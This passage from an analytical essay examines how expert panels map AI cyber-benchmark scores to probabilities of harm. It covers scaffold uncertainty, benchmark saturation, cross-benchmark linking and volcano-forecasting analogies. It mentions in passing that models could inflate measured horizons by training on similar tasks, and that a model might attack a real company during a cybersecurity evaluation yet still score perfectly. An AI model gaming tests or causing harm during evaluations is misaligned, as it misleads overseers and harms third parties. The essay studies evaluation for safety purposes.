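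The evaluators' 60% should depend on how hard they tried. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(C \mid B, T) \propto P(B \mid C, T)\, P(C)$$

Suppose that before the test they gave a two-thirds chance that the system's capability was 244 minutes and a one-third chance that it was 123 minutes. With their simple scaffold, a system with the higher capability would still score 123 minutes 75% of the time. After a score of 123 minutes, the chance that the system has the higher capability is therefore 60%, since 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.333) = 0.6. If a thorough test would have missed the higher capability only 10% of the time, that chance would be 17% after the same score, and the probability of harm would be 37.5% instead of 43.1%.

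The formula assumes that the score and test conditions provide no further information about harm once *C* is known. This can fail when a capability appears only with an elaborate scaffold, because the capability may then be out of reach for some criminals. *C* therefore has to mean what the attackers in the scenario can get out of the system. The formula also assumes that one number is enough to describe capability. AISI found that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30% of tasks, so a single scale of difficulty is only an approximation.

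### Three ways to allow for the doubt

Modellers can fix the test conditions in the question, for example by asking about "a system that reaches this task with a simple scaffold, 2.5 million tokens and one attempt". AISI caps the budget at 2.5 million tokens and uses a simple scaffold so that it can compare models over time, and it acknowledges that this understates what they can do. In a mapping, fixed conditions give every score the same definition. But the security experts then have to guess how much more attackers could get out of the system, which testers are better placed to judge. The mapping will also become less accurate if newer models gain more from better conditions, because the same capped score will then stand for a higher capability.

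A simpler method is to add a safety margin. The user of the mapping raises the score by a set amount, say one anchor, before reading off the probability. This is reasonable when a company has to decide quickly whether to take precautions, since underestimating the risk may be the worse mistake. But a fixed margin doesn't depend on how careful the test was, and if the model scored well by memorising answers, raising the score makes it even more misleading. Margins also accumulate when they are applied at every node of a risk model.

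To see how much, suppose that an attack has five steps and that the pilot's figures apply to each:

| Treatment of the doubt about the scaffold | One step | All five steps |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | 35.4% | 0.6% |
| Average at each step, then multiply | 43.1% | 1.5% |
| Multiply for each capability, then average | 43.1% | 1.8% |
| Add a margin of one anchor | 48.2% | 2.6% |

The 1.8% is correct if the same hidden capability determines all five steps. A more capable system helps more at every step, so the simulation should draw one value of *C* per run and use it for all five. The margin overstates each step's chance of success by only five points, but it overstates the whole attack's chance by almost half.

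A score is most informative when evaluators supply the distribution over *C* with it. They know which scaffolds they tried, whether the score was still rising when the tokens ran out, and whether the logs contain copied answers. Security experts can then concentrate on what attackers would do with a given capability. The evaluators' 60% is also a judgment, and a company that tests its own model has a reason to make it low. But other people can check it fairly soon by building a better scaffold and rerunning the test. If systems with a stated 60% chance of moving up an anchor do so only a quarter of the time, the evaluators should lower their next estimates.

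This practice needs more testing than a single score does. AISI already evaluates frontier models at several budgets and is working on ways to predict results at large budgets from runs at small ones. If those predictions prove reliable, they would provide much of the distribution. Evaluators would still have to rely on experience with earlier models to account for new scaffolds and memorised answers. The predictions also can't help much when a system has already solved nearly every task in the test.

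### Margins that count twice

An expert who knows that tests tend to understate what AI systems can do may raise an estimate without saying so. This could have happened in the pilot, because the organisers told participants that the attacker could use the model in any way, including with a scaffold. One expert might take the named task as the limit of what anyone could get from the model, while another might take it as the limit in the benchmark's own test and assume that criminals would do better.

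Suppose that every expert makes the second assumption and sees a 60% chance that attackers can move the system up one anchor. At 123 minutes, they answer 43.1% instead of 35.4%. At 244 minutes, they answer 0.4 × 48.2% + 0.6 × 58.2% = 54.2%. An evaluator who doesn't know this then applies the same 60% chance to their answers:

$$0.4 \times 43.1\% + 0.6 \times 54.2\% = 49.8\%$$

This is higher than the 48.2% that would be right if the better scaffold were certain to work. If the evaluator adds a margin of one anchor instead, the result is 54.2%. Experts can also adjust in the other direction without saying so. The participant who noted that building tools around language models is still hard may have assumed that criminals would get less out of the system than testers do.

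The question should make clear who makes the allowance. If evaluators supply the distribution, the question could read, "With the best scaffold and budget available to this group, the system reliably solves this task and nothing harder." If the experts make the allowance, the question should describe the test, and nobody should adjust their answers afterwards.

Organisers can check whether the experts have understood the distinction by asking about one anchor task twice, once as the AI's true limit and once as only a test result. For example, an expert might answer 35.4% to the first version and 43.1% to the second, a rise of 7.7 points. If the same expert's true-limit answer for the next anchor is 12.8 points above the 35.4%, the expert has assumed a 60% chance (7.7 / 12.8) that the AI's true limit is at that next anchor. The evaluators can compare that figure with their own estimate.

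## What happens to the estimates when models reach the top of the test

Evaluators who suspect that a weak scaffold held a system back can build a better one and test again. That doesn't help once the system solves every task, because there is no higher score for it to reach. The benchmark is then *saturated*, and a full score shows only that the system's capability is at or above the level of the hardest task. The probability of harm at that score is an average over everything above the line:

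$$P(\text{harm} \mid B = \max) = \sum_{c \,\ge\, c_{\max}} P(\text{harm} \mid C = c)\; P(C = c \mid C \ge c_{\max})$$

The weights in this average depend on which systems exist, so they change as new systems come out.

### One score for three systems

Three hypothetical systems could all get full scores on the test, yet an attack step could succeed 50% of the time with the weakest, 60% with the middle one and 80% with the strongest.

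| | Weakest | Middle | Strongest | Average at full score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the step succeeds | 50% | 60% | 80% | |
| Mix that the experts picture | 70% | 20% | 10% | 55% |
| Actual mix a year later | 10% | 30% | 60% | 71% |

The experts answer 55%, which is right for the systems they have in mind. A year later the answer should be 71%, although the benchmark, the score and the attackers have not changed. The relative increase is larger over a whole attack. If an attack has five such steps and the same system helps with all of them, the attack's chance of success rises from 7% to 22%.

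More careful wording changes the problem but doesn't solve it. SaferAI's strict condition describes a system that solves the named task and mostly fails at anything harder. At the top of the test, experts who follow this condition should picture only the weakest of the three systems and answer 50%. That estimate stays the same as stronger systems appear, but it doesn't apply to them, and nobody can tell from a full score which systems it does apply to.

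### Cybench from 12.5% to 100%

SaferAI chose Cybench partly because the best systems still scored well below the maximum. Here is how long that lasted:

| Date | System | Cybench score |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | GPT-4o | 12.5% |
| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | about 20% |
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | 38% |
| September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 55% |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 89% |
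| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 100% |

Murray and colleagues cite the two earliest scores. The next two come from TakeoverBench, a website that collects such results, and the last three from *Section 3*, an online digest of the cyber chapter in Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview. According to the digest, Anthropic no longer considers Cybench informative enough about the most capable models.

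AI World describes the Opus 4.6 result as success within 30 tries, which would be a much weaker achievement than success on a single attempt. The digest lists it as a single-attempt rate, and 30 was probably the number of trials per task that Anthropic averaged. If the model succeeded in all 30 trials of a task, we can be 95% confident that its true success rate on that task is above 90%, which just meets SaferAI's nine-in-ten condition.

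The 2026 scores cover only 35 tasks, because Anthropic's testing infrastructure couldn't run the rest. Under the rule that Murray and colleagues used for Sonnet 4.5, every untested task counts as a failure, so a system that solves all 35 tasks lands at position 35 of 42. This rounds down to the human panel's anchor at position 34. The top anchor is at position 38, so no system that takes the 35-task version can reach it under this rule. Dropping the rule makes sense here, since a system that solves everything it attempts would probably solve some of the remaining tasks too, but a user of the mapping should find out which tasks are missing.

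Murray and colleagues ran their last simulations in October 2025, when the best published score was 55%. Anthropic reported the full score about four months later. The team reports that questioning experts about a single scenario takes weeks or months, so a team that began recruiting a panel in October could easily have finished after the test stopped distinguishing the leading systems. Covering all nine scenarios with human experts, one after another at two months each, would have taken a year and a half.

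### Time horizons above 16 hours

METR's time horizon can also run into this problem. A length of time has no maximum, but METR estimates the horizon from a finite set of tasks. It fits a curve to each system's success rate against the time that a human expert needs, and reads off the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. If the system succeeds more than half the time even on the longest tasks, the crossing point lies beyond the data. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

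An invented system shows why. It solves 70% of 8-hour tasks, and its success rate on 16-hour tasks is uncertain. A straight line in log-odds and log time through the two points gives these horizons:

| Success on 16-hour tasks | Time horizon |
|---|---|
| 55% | 20 hours |
| 60% | 30 hours |
| 65% | 105 hours |

If the test has 20 tasks of about 16 hours each, one more success raises the success rate on those tasks by five percentage points, which can more than triple the time horizon.

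METR's real results show a similar pattern. For Claude Opus 4.6, the newsletter Understanding AI reports an interval of 5 to 66 hours, and METR's staff publicly warned people not to rely on the figure. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks, so there were too few failures to show where its limit was. According to a summary of *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, METR's collection has about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours.

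The choice of statistical method also matters more near the top of the test. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), correcting one modelling mistake lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of earlier models by less. Users of Cybench can see that the score has stopped at 100%, but a time horizon keeps rising after it is no longer very informative, so it needs a printed warning.

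### What the "saturated" setting still shows

The cyberattack report has a setting for AI systems at the top of both benchmarks, where the modelled risk is generally higher than with the AI of 2025. Murray and colleagues describe this setting as reliable success on every task, but in practice it corresponds to two anchors, the Cybench task Randsubware and a flaw in the software PyTorch Lightning. The PyTorch flaw is the hardest of the 47 entries in the BountyBench ranking, but four Cybench tasks rank as harder than Randsubware.

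For a system that has passed both anchors, the setting gives a lower bound on the risk but doesn't show how far above that bound the risk is. The bound holds only if the experts judged the two anchors correctly, more capability never reduces the risk, and attackers and defenders still behave as the experts imagined in 2025.

This makes the setting nearly useless for judging a new release. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview get the same Cybench reading, so the nodes that depend on Cybench get the same values. Yet the blogger kenhuangus reports that Mythos Preview scored 0.83 on CyberGym, which tests whether AI systems can reproduce known flaws in real software, while Opus 4.6 scored 0.67. The two models also performed differently in the UK AI Security Institute's simulated network attacks.

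A full score on Cybench also gives no direct information about performance on BountyBench, the ransomware model's other indicator. Murray and colleagues noted in 2025 that the BountyBench leaderboard lacked results for newer AI models. Someone who knows only a system's Cybench score can therefore set about half of the ransomware model to "saturated" but has to guess the rest.

When the nine experts answered, nobody had seen a system at this level. Their combined estimates had longer tails at higher capabilities, with more weight on extreme harm. Murray and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of judging something unobserved. Security professionals have since worked with such systems and could now answer from experience, so it would be worthwhile to ask them about the same two anchors again, in the same wording.

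A new panel would still be limited to the nine scenarios. The ransomware scenario, for example, assumes a group of about ten people. If a stronger system lets one person do the work of ten, much of the added harm will come from attackers the scenario leaves out. Murray and colleagues accept that entirely new kinds of AI-enabled attack would need a different approach.

### Why a middling score ages too

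The harm implied by a score also changes with time, even if the score is far from the ceiling, at 50% for example. This is partly because crime changes. The ransomware group Cl0p used to steal its victims' data and encrypt their systems, but now it increasingly just steals the data. An AI system's help with encryption doesn't matter in those attacks. The sums involved change too. Murray and colleagues cite a report that ransomware payments fell by 36% in a single year. They expect to have to update, retire and replace their models continually.

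The systems that get a given score also change over time. In September 2025, a system that solved about half of Cybench was among the best, and its developer controlled access to it. A year later, a system with that score is far behind the leaders and may well be a small model that anyone can download and run without safeguards. That would tend to raise the number of attackers. But defenders have had a year to use better systems than the attacker's, which would tend to lower each attacker's chance of success. An expert who answered in 2025 could hardly have accounted for both effects.

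Training can also weaken the link between a score and general skill. *How to game the METR plot* points out that in 2025 the leading models' horizons lay between one and four hours, a range in which METR had only 14 tasks. The topics of those tasks are public, so a company could train a model on similar material and raise its measured horizon, perhaps without meaning to. A commenter replied that the overall trend rests on six years of results and on other datasets. This is a good defence of the trend, but someone using a score-to-harm mapping relies on a single system's score, which could still be inflated.

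Suppose that in 2025 every system that scores 50% has broad skills and gives attackers a 45% chance of succeeding at some step of an attack. Two years later, half of the systems with that score reached it by being trained on similar puzzles, and they give attackers only a 35% chance. The average is now 40%. If better defences then stop a tenth of the attempts that would have succeeded, the average falls to 36%, but a mapping from scores to probabilities made in 2025 would still give 45%.

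Adding harder tasks doesn't fix this kind of ageing. Organisers could detect it by asking a panel two or three of the old anchor questions every year, with the same wording but with the current state of crime and defence as background. If the answers have changed by more than experts usually disagree with each other, the whole mapping needs to be replaced.

### Extending the curve or replacing the test

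The easiest response to a full score is to extend the experts' curve beyond the last anchor. Two reasonable ways of extending the pilot's answers as far as Cybench's slowest task already gave estimates 29 percentage points apart. A saturated test adds to this uncertainty because a full score doesn't give a position on the horizontal axis, so the modeller doesn't know how far to extend the curve.

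The modeller could estimate the system's position from its release date and the trend in earlier systems, but such trends have not held. In November 2025, the UK AI Security Institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks that AI could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had revised the figure to 4.7 months. Over one year, the first rate multiplies task length by 2.8 and the second by 5.9. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded even the faster trend.

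Forecasters who allow for such uncertainty give wide date ranges. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced METR's time horizon, extrapolates that AI will be able to complete month-long tasks sometime between mid-2028 and mid-2031, and cautions that the trend may change. A three-year range is too wide for a company to place a model it wants to release next month.

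On a harder benchmark, a system's score again indicates how capable it is, but it is difficult to find a benchmark that will stay hard enough. SaferAI reviewed 24 benchmarks in 2025, including CyberGym and CVE-Bench. By April 2026, Mythos Preview had reached 83% on CyberGym. By June, according to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026), GPT-5.5 had reached 93.1% on CVE-Bench, and 96.3% on OpenAI's set of professional-level security competition tasks when it had 12 tries at each. Choosing CyberGym or CVE-Bench instead of Cybench would have delayed the problem for SaferAI by a few months at most. In September 2026, Anthropic was reporting results on newer tests such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym.

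Every new benchmark also needs new answers from experts. Frontier models' scores on Cybench rose from about 20% to 100% in twelve months. If a panel had started at the beginning of that period and taken three months, its mapping would have been useful for frontier models for nine months. The new answers won't necessarily be consistent with the old ones, since experts' estimates rose at different rates on Cybench and BountyBench. Organisers could check for consistency by also asking the new panel about one of the old anchors.

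### Linking tests through systems that took both

Examiners use a statistical method called *item response theory* to compare pupils who sat different exams. It assumes that a pupil's chance of answering a question correctly depends on the pupil's ability minus the question's difficulty. Each question also has a *discrimination*, which determines how sharply that chance rises with ability. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018) applies this method to AI, treating AI systems as pupils and tasks as questions.

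Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, apply the idea to whole benchmarks. They model the score of system *m* on benchmark *b* as

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

where $C_m$ is the system's capability, $D_b$ the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha_b$ its slope. A system whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. A computer finds the values that best fit all the known scores at once. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairs.

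In an invented example of a link, the old test has a difficulty of 130 and both tests have a slope of 0.1. A real analysis would have to estimate the slopes too.

| | Old test | New test | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 73% | 27% | 140 |
| System B | 100% | 82% | 165 |

System A's score on the old test places it at 140. Since it gets 27% on the new test, the new test's difficulty must be about 150. System B's 82% on the new test then places it at 165, which its full score on the old test could not have shown. The two tests can be linked only through a system like A, which scored somewhere in the middle on both.

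The research organisation Epoch AI uses this method for its Epoch Capabilities Index, on a scale where Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty but different slopes. To raise its expected score from 20% to 80%, a system needs to gain about 13 points on the index for ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, and about 35 for the machine-learning test WeirdML. Ho and colleagues' estimate of how fast the leading models improve works out at roughly 13 to 16 points a year on this scale. A benchmark like ARC-AGI would therefore separate the leading systems for about a year, and one like WeirdML for more than two. A mapping is likely to last longer if its benchmark has a shallow slope as well as a low starting score.

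Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* calls the index "saturation-proof". That is fair for ranking systems, as long as somebody keeps adding harder tests and enough systems take them. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, and a very strong model may have fewer than four. Ho and colleagues also think they overestimate the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because hardly any models have done well on them yet. A model that does well on such a benchmark would then get too high a capability estimate.

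The index gives a model's position on the capability scale, but not its probability of causing harm. If the experts' highest anchor corresponds to 150 points and a new system scores 165, no expert has estimated the probability of harm at 165. The index is still useful because the organisers can keep the existing estimates up to 150 and ask a panel only about higher scores.

The choice of index matters because one number can't describe every system well. Ho and colleagues found that several Claude models did better than their overall capability predicted on the software benchmark SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test that involves images. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* addresses this kind of problem by estimating four separate skills. A model with exceptional hacking skills could similarly have an ordinary overall index, and a cyber risk model that used the index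 would understate its danger. An index built only from security tests would be better, but fewer systems have results on enough of them.

*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* also argues that the distances on the index, like those on an IQ scale, come from the statistical model. A rise from 130 to 140 need not matter as much in the real world as a rise from 160 to 170. Fitting a straight line to the experts' answers and extending it along the index would treat the two rises as equal only by convention.

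### Task length and expiry dates

Task length avoids part of that objection, because experts know what a day or a week of skilled work is. Researchers can also ask them about lengths no test yet covers: "Suppose a system reliably completes intrusions that take a skilled professional a month." But someone still has to measure whether a system meets the condition. To establish that a task takes 200 hours, a skilled person has to spend five working weeks on it.

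The tasks must also come from the right field, because a horizon measured on programming tasks is a poor stand-in for one measured on attacks. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) gives horizons for using a computer by sight that are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. It also notes that OpenAI found no relation between a job's price and how often a model succeeded on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance jobs, although better-paid jobs presumably take longer.

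Organisers could also state when the mapping expires, for example after twelve months or once any system solves 80% of the benchmark, whichever comes first. On Cybench, the 80% threshold would have retired the 2025 mapping when Claude Opus 4.5 reached 89%, one model before the full score. A sudden acceleration in AI progress could be another trigger. In simulations by Ho and colleagues, their index detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months, but it also raised a false alarm in 38% of cases with no acceleration. That false alarm rate is too high for reconvening a full panel, but acceptable for rechecking a few anchors.

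An expiry date keeps people from trusting an outdated estimate, but it doesn't provide a new one. A company with a model to release will use something else in the meantime, and the expired estimate may still be better than nothing if the company treats it as a lower bound on the probability of harm. Linking tests and questioning a small panel about the new range seems the most practical combination, since it takes less of the experts' time than starting again. It would still leave some months in which the best systems are beyond the range the mapping covers.

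### How Anthropic decides once its tests are full

One of Anthropic's danger thresholds is the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Anthropic had planned to rule this out for any model that failed enough benchmark tasks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that the model had roughly reached the scores at which the tasks can no longer rule it out. The company decided whether the model had crossed the threshold based mainly on qualitative impressions of its work on long tasks and a survey of Anthropic staff. None of the 16 respondents believed that the model could replace such a researcher, then or with the scaffolding improvements expected soon.

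This expert elicitation is small and crude. All 16 people could have answered "no" whether they put the probability at 1% or 30%, and the result would have looked the same. They also all work for the same company, so their judgments are not independent. Asking for probabilities, ranges and reasons, as SaferAI does, would have taken little more effort.

Anthropic acknowledges that such judgments are difficult and subjective, and has tried to make less depend on them. Since Claude Opus 4.5, it has committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every frontier model more capable than that one, to the standard that applies above the threshold. This precaution holds whether or not the staff's judgments are right. For biological risks, the company already relied on uplift trials and on experts who try to get dangerous help from the model, and it expects to depend more on expert judgment for other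 risks.

In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the outside observer thezvi agreed with the decision to release the model, but argued that the process behind it was breaking down and doubted that this process would reliably give the right answer for Claude Opus 5.

Anthropic added a linked scale for Claude Mythos Preview, whose *System Card* (2026) refers to the company's internal version of the Epoch index. According to the digest *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the company combines internal and public benchmarks and uses the result to track the pace of progress as part of its threshold evaluations. The scale can show that a model is further ahead of its predecessor than expected from the trend, but people still have to judge whether that makes the model dangerous.

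By September 2026, events not reflected in benchmark scores had begun to influence those judgments. In its card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported increased uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved during cybersecurity evaluations. A benchmark score records only whether a model completed its task, so a model that attacks a real company along the way can still get a perfect score.

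## Eruption probabilities conditioned on monitoring signals

Volcanologists also have to turn measurements into probabilities with few past disasters to learn from. Whakaari (White Island), a volcano in New Zealand, erupted six times between 2011 and November 2019. That is a long record for the field, but it only narrows the average chance of an eruption in any 48 hours to between about 0.08% and 0.9%. Many volcanoes have never erupted while being monitored.

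Volcanologists monitor signs of rising magma, which breaks rock, causing small earthquakes, and can lift the ground and release gases such as sulphur dioxide. These signals are often ambiguous. For example, a fall in sulphur dioxide may mean that the magma is settling down, or that gas has become trapped and an explosion is near (Hincks, Komorowski and colleagues, 2014, *Retrospective analysis of uncertain eruption precursors at La Soufrière volcano, Guadeloupe, 1975–77*). The volcanologist Brad Scott explained in the NZ Herald's *So how did scientists work out probabilities?* that scientists can calculate probabilities for aftershocks because they follow a well-defined law of decay, but that volcanoes have no such law.

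Volcanologists therefore rely on expert elicitation, in two main ways. Some panels decide in advance how much each reading should count, and a computer later calculates the probability without further input from them. A score-to-harm mapping works the same way. Other panels judge the probability from the latest data each time.

### Event trees and BET_EF

An *event tree* breaks an eruption into a sequence of questions. Is the volcano restless? If so, is magma the cause? If it is, will there be an eruption within a set period, such as a month? Where will it break out, and how large will it be? Each question is a node, and each probability supposes the answers before it, as in SaferAI's attack chain:

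$$P = P(\text{unrest}) \times P(\text{magma} \mid \text{unrest}) \times P(\text{eruption} \mid \text{magma}) \times P(\text{place} \mid \text{eruption}) \times P(\text{size} \mid \text{place})$$

*BET_EF* (Marzocchi, Sandri and Selva, 2008) presents a program, Bayesian Event Tree for Eruption Forecasting, that fills in such a tree for any volcano. While a volcano is quiet, the probabilities come from its past eruptions, similar volcanoes and theory. Once it becomes restless, the monitoring readings largely determine the probabilities at the early nodes.

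For each of these nodes, experts choose which quantities to monitor and give each one a weight, a lower threshold and an upper threshold. A reading's degree of anomaly is 0 at or below the lower threshold and 1 at or above the upper one. Between the two, it rises gradually, much as modellers fill in values between score anchors. With a single threshold, one extra earthquake could change a reading from normal to anomalous.

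The program adds up the weighted anomalies and converts the sum into a probability:

$$Z = \sum_i w_i z_i, \qquad p = 1 - a\,e^{-bZ}$$

Here $z_i$ is the degree of anomaly of quantity *i*, $w_i$ is its weight, and *a* and *b* are constants that set where the curve starts and how fast it rises. The following invented example concerns the magma node and uses a straight line between the thresholds:

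| Quantity | Lower threshold | Upper threshold | Reading | Anomaly | Weight | Weighted anomaly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earthquakes per day | 5 | 15 | 12 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Uplift, cm per month | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.0 |
| Sulphur dioxide | absent | present | absent | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The sum is 1.7, so with *a* = 0.8 and *b* = 0.5, the probability that magma is causing the unrest is 66%, compared with 20% if no reading were abnormal. If sulphur dioxide then appeared, the probability would rise to 87%. Suppose the experts also give a 30% chance of an eruption if magma is moving, and a 25% chance that an eruption would be near a town. Without the sulphur dioxide, the chance of an eruption near the town is 0.66 × 0.30 × 0.25, or about 5%.

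The result depends heavily on the thresholds. If the experts had set the upper threshold for uplift at 5 cm instead of 3 cm, the same readings would have given a probability of 56% instead of 66%. BET_EF puts a distribution around each probability to express this kind of uncertainty, but the distribution can't show whether 3 cm or 5 cm is right.

### Setting thresholds at Campi Flegrei

Campi Flegrei, a large volcanic depression beside Naples, last erupted in 1538, so its scientists have no monitored eruption from which to derive thresholds for monitoring signals. By 2010, they had spent more than four years setting the thresholds by judgment. About 40 specialists in volcanology and monitoring, from two projects funded by Italy's civil protection department, first learned the statistical methods at regular meetings, then gave their judgments in open sessions. Before and after each session,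 they debated in meetings and on a web forum how accurate and relevant each measurement was.

This is far more preparation than the security experts in SaferAI's two-hour pilot had. It also took place outside any emergency, which is a main advantage of fixing the thresholds in advance. When scientists disagree in public during a crisis, the authorities may not know whom to follow. Even after this preparation, the thresholds and weights were not final. In 2024, researchers presented results from new sessions at Campi Flegrei, with another list of weighted quantities and the values that count as abnormal.

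Changes in the monitoring network are another reason to revisit such a model. *Development of a Bayesian event tree for short-term eruption onset forecasting* applied BET_EF to Taupō, a New Zealand volcano with 17 recorded episodes of unrest between 1877 and 2019. Thirty volcanologists and monitoring scientists chose the monitored quantities. When the researchers ran the model on all 17 episodes, they found that the probabilities shifted over time, partly because the monitoring network had changed and partly because each episode without an eruption added to the record. An extra seismometer can raise the earthquake count without any change in the volcano, just as a better scaffold can raise an AI model's score.

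### Montserrat and the weighting of experts

The Soufrière Hills volcano began erupting in 1995 on the Caribbean island of Montserrat, where about 12,000 people lived. Scientists could not spend four years on thresholds, so they judged the probabilities directly and repeatedly, giving more weight to experts who had done well on calibration questions. According to Hincks and colleagues, a panel in 1995–96 could answer a carefully chosen set of questions, including the calibration questions, in about an hour and have the results an hour later. Aspinall and Wadge (2015), in *Risk assessment case history*, describe quantitative assessments that continued from 1997 to 2014. The main hazard assessments covered the next six months, which was long enough for the authorities to act and short enough for a useful forecast.

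The weighting follows the "classical model" of the mathematician Roger Cooke, which Aspinall (2006), in *Structured elicitation of expert judgement for probabilistic hazard and risk assessment*, adapted for the Montserrat crisis. For every calibration question, an expert gives three numbers: a value that the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, a median, and a value that it has a 5% chance of exceeding. If the expert is well calibrated, about 5% of the true answers will fall below the range, 45% in its lower part, 45% in its upper part and 5% above it. As Aspinall (2013), in *Expert elicitation procedure*, puts it, the score tests the hypothesis that "this expert is well calibrated". It is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would, by chance, do at least as badly:

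$$C = P\left(\chi^2_3 \ge 2N \sum_{i=1}^{4} s_i \ln \frac{s_i}{p_i}\right)$$

*N* is the number of questions, $s_i$ is the share of true answers that fell in each of the four intervals, $p_i$ is the expected share, and $\chi^2_3$ is a standard statistical distribution. Here are three invented experts who each answer ten questions:

| Expert | Below the range | Lower part | Upper part | Above the range | Calibration score |
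|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0.55 |
| Realistic | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Overconfident | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0.002 |

An expert could score well on calibration by giving enormous ranges most of the time. Cooke therefore multiplies the calibration score by an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges, and the product sets the expert's weight. The organisers can also give no weight to anyone whose calibration score falls below a cutoff. In this example, even if the overconfident expert's information score were three times the cautious expert's, the cautious expert would still have about a hundred times the weight.

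Ten questions are enough to expose gross overconfidence but too few to rank the other two experts reliably, since one or two surprising answers would reverse their order. The method also assumes that skill on the calibration questions carries over to the real ones. It has been used widely. Cooke and Goossens report a database of more than 67,000 expert judgments at the Technical University of Delft, on subjects including nuclear power and ladder accidents.

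Tadini (2022), in *Structured elicitation at Piton de la Fournaise volcano*, calls Montserrat the classic success of structured expert elicitation. Tadini also cites a review by Wadge and Aspinall in writing that expert elicitation can have "real prognostic value" for volcanic hazards. Because Aspinall adapted the procedure for the Montserrat crisis, an outside comparison of the forecasts with what happened would be more persuasive.

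### Guadeloupe in 1976, judged again in 2007

In 1976, scientists argued in public about whether La Soufrière, a volcano on the island of Guadeloupe, was about to erupt. About 73,000 people left their homes for six months, which cost about $342 million. The volcano produced 26 steam explosions over nine months, but no magma reached the surface and nobody died.

Hincks and colleagues applied a formal method, a *Bayesian network*, to the evidence in retrospect. The network is a diagram whose nodes are events and whose arrows show which events influence others. Five of the nodes are hidden processes, such as magma rising from below. Ten more are observations, such as the number of earthquakes or the presence of fresh volcanic glass in the ash. The last is the outcome over the following three months: no eruption, a steam-driven eruption, a magmatic eruption or a sideways magmatic blast.

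Seven volcanologists met for two days in Bristol in November 2007 and estimated 62 conditional probabilities. For the observations, they estimated how likely each sign was given its possible causes, such as the probability of detecting sulphur dioxide if magma is rising and if it isn't. A computer then used Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each cause given the signs. SaferAI's experts make that harder inference in their heads when they estimate an attacker's chance of success directly from a benchmark result.

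The panel's pooled medians appear in *A Bayesian Belief Network for a retrospective analysis of the 1976 Guadeloupe*, the published record of the session. They show how little some of the signs were worth. The experts thought that if magma was stirring at depth, there was a 10% chance of its rising within three months. The last column applies Bayes' rule to that 10%, one sign at a time:

| Sign | Chance of seeing it if magma is rising | Chance if it isn't | Chance that magma is rising, given the sign |
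|---|---|---|---|
| Sulphur dioxide | 69% | 50% | 13% |
| Fresh glass | 79% | 16% | 35% |

Sulphur dioxide barely changes the estimate because the experts thought they would often detect it anyway. Fresh glass is a stronger sign, and some scientists reported it in August 1976. What they found was probably old material from an eruption around 1530, or even misidentified clay. The experts had allowed for such mistakes in their 16%, so the network could use the reported glass as evidence but not proof.

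Hincks and colleagues also calculated how much each observation reduced the uncertainty about an eruption. Their measure, mutual information, is the quantity the Forecasting Research Institute uses as the value of information, though Hincks and colleagues express it as a percentage of the total uncertainty. Earthquakes, especially shallow ones, were the most informative observations, while tilt measurements and sulphur dioxide were of little use. These results describe what the experts believed about the signs, since the numbers were not based on a record of eruptions.

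The seven experts disagreed widely. One gave a median of about 10% for the probability of frequent earthquakes if magma was moving at depth, and another gave about 85%. The pooled median was 50%. On a question about tilt, the facilitator complained that the pooled value "doesn't reflect anyone's view!!" The average for the hardest task in SaferAI's pilot has the same problem, because it lies between the two groups' answers.

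The panel did not use calibration questions to weight its members, because it was small and its members had different specialisms. As a check, the facilitator weighted members by his own view of their experience, counting the most experienced about 4.5 times as much as the least. The pooled answers hardly changed, so the choice of weights mattered much less here than the experts' uncertainty.

For 31 August 1976, at the height of the crisis, the network gave an average probability of about 50% for no eruption and 40% for a magmatic eruption or blast. Hincks and colleagues conclude that the evacuation was defensible and that the scientists who were certain either way had no good basis for their certainty. That seems right, but the network did poorly at predicting what happened. On 9 July, the day after the first explosion, it gave only about a 10% chance of a steam-driven eruption in the next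 three months and rated no eruption as most likely, but the explosions continued. One reason for the error is that the network did not account for the explosion that had just happened.

The exercise also could not remove hindsight. The experts said they could not return to what was known in 1976, and some of them knew the events well. So their estimates can't show how accurate such a panel would have been at the time.

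### Whakaari before and after the eruption of 2019

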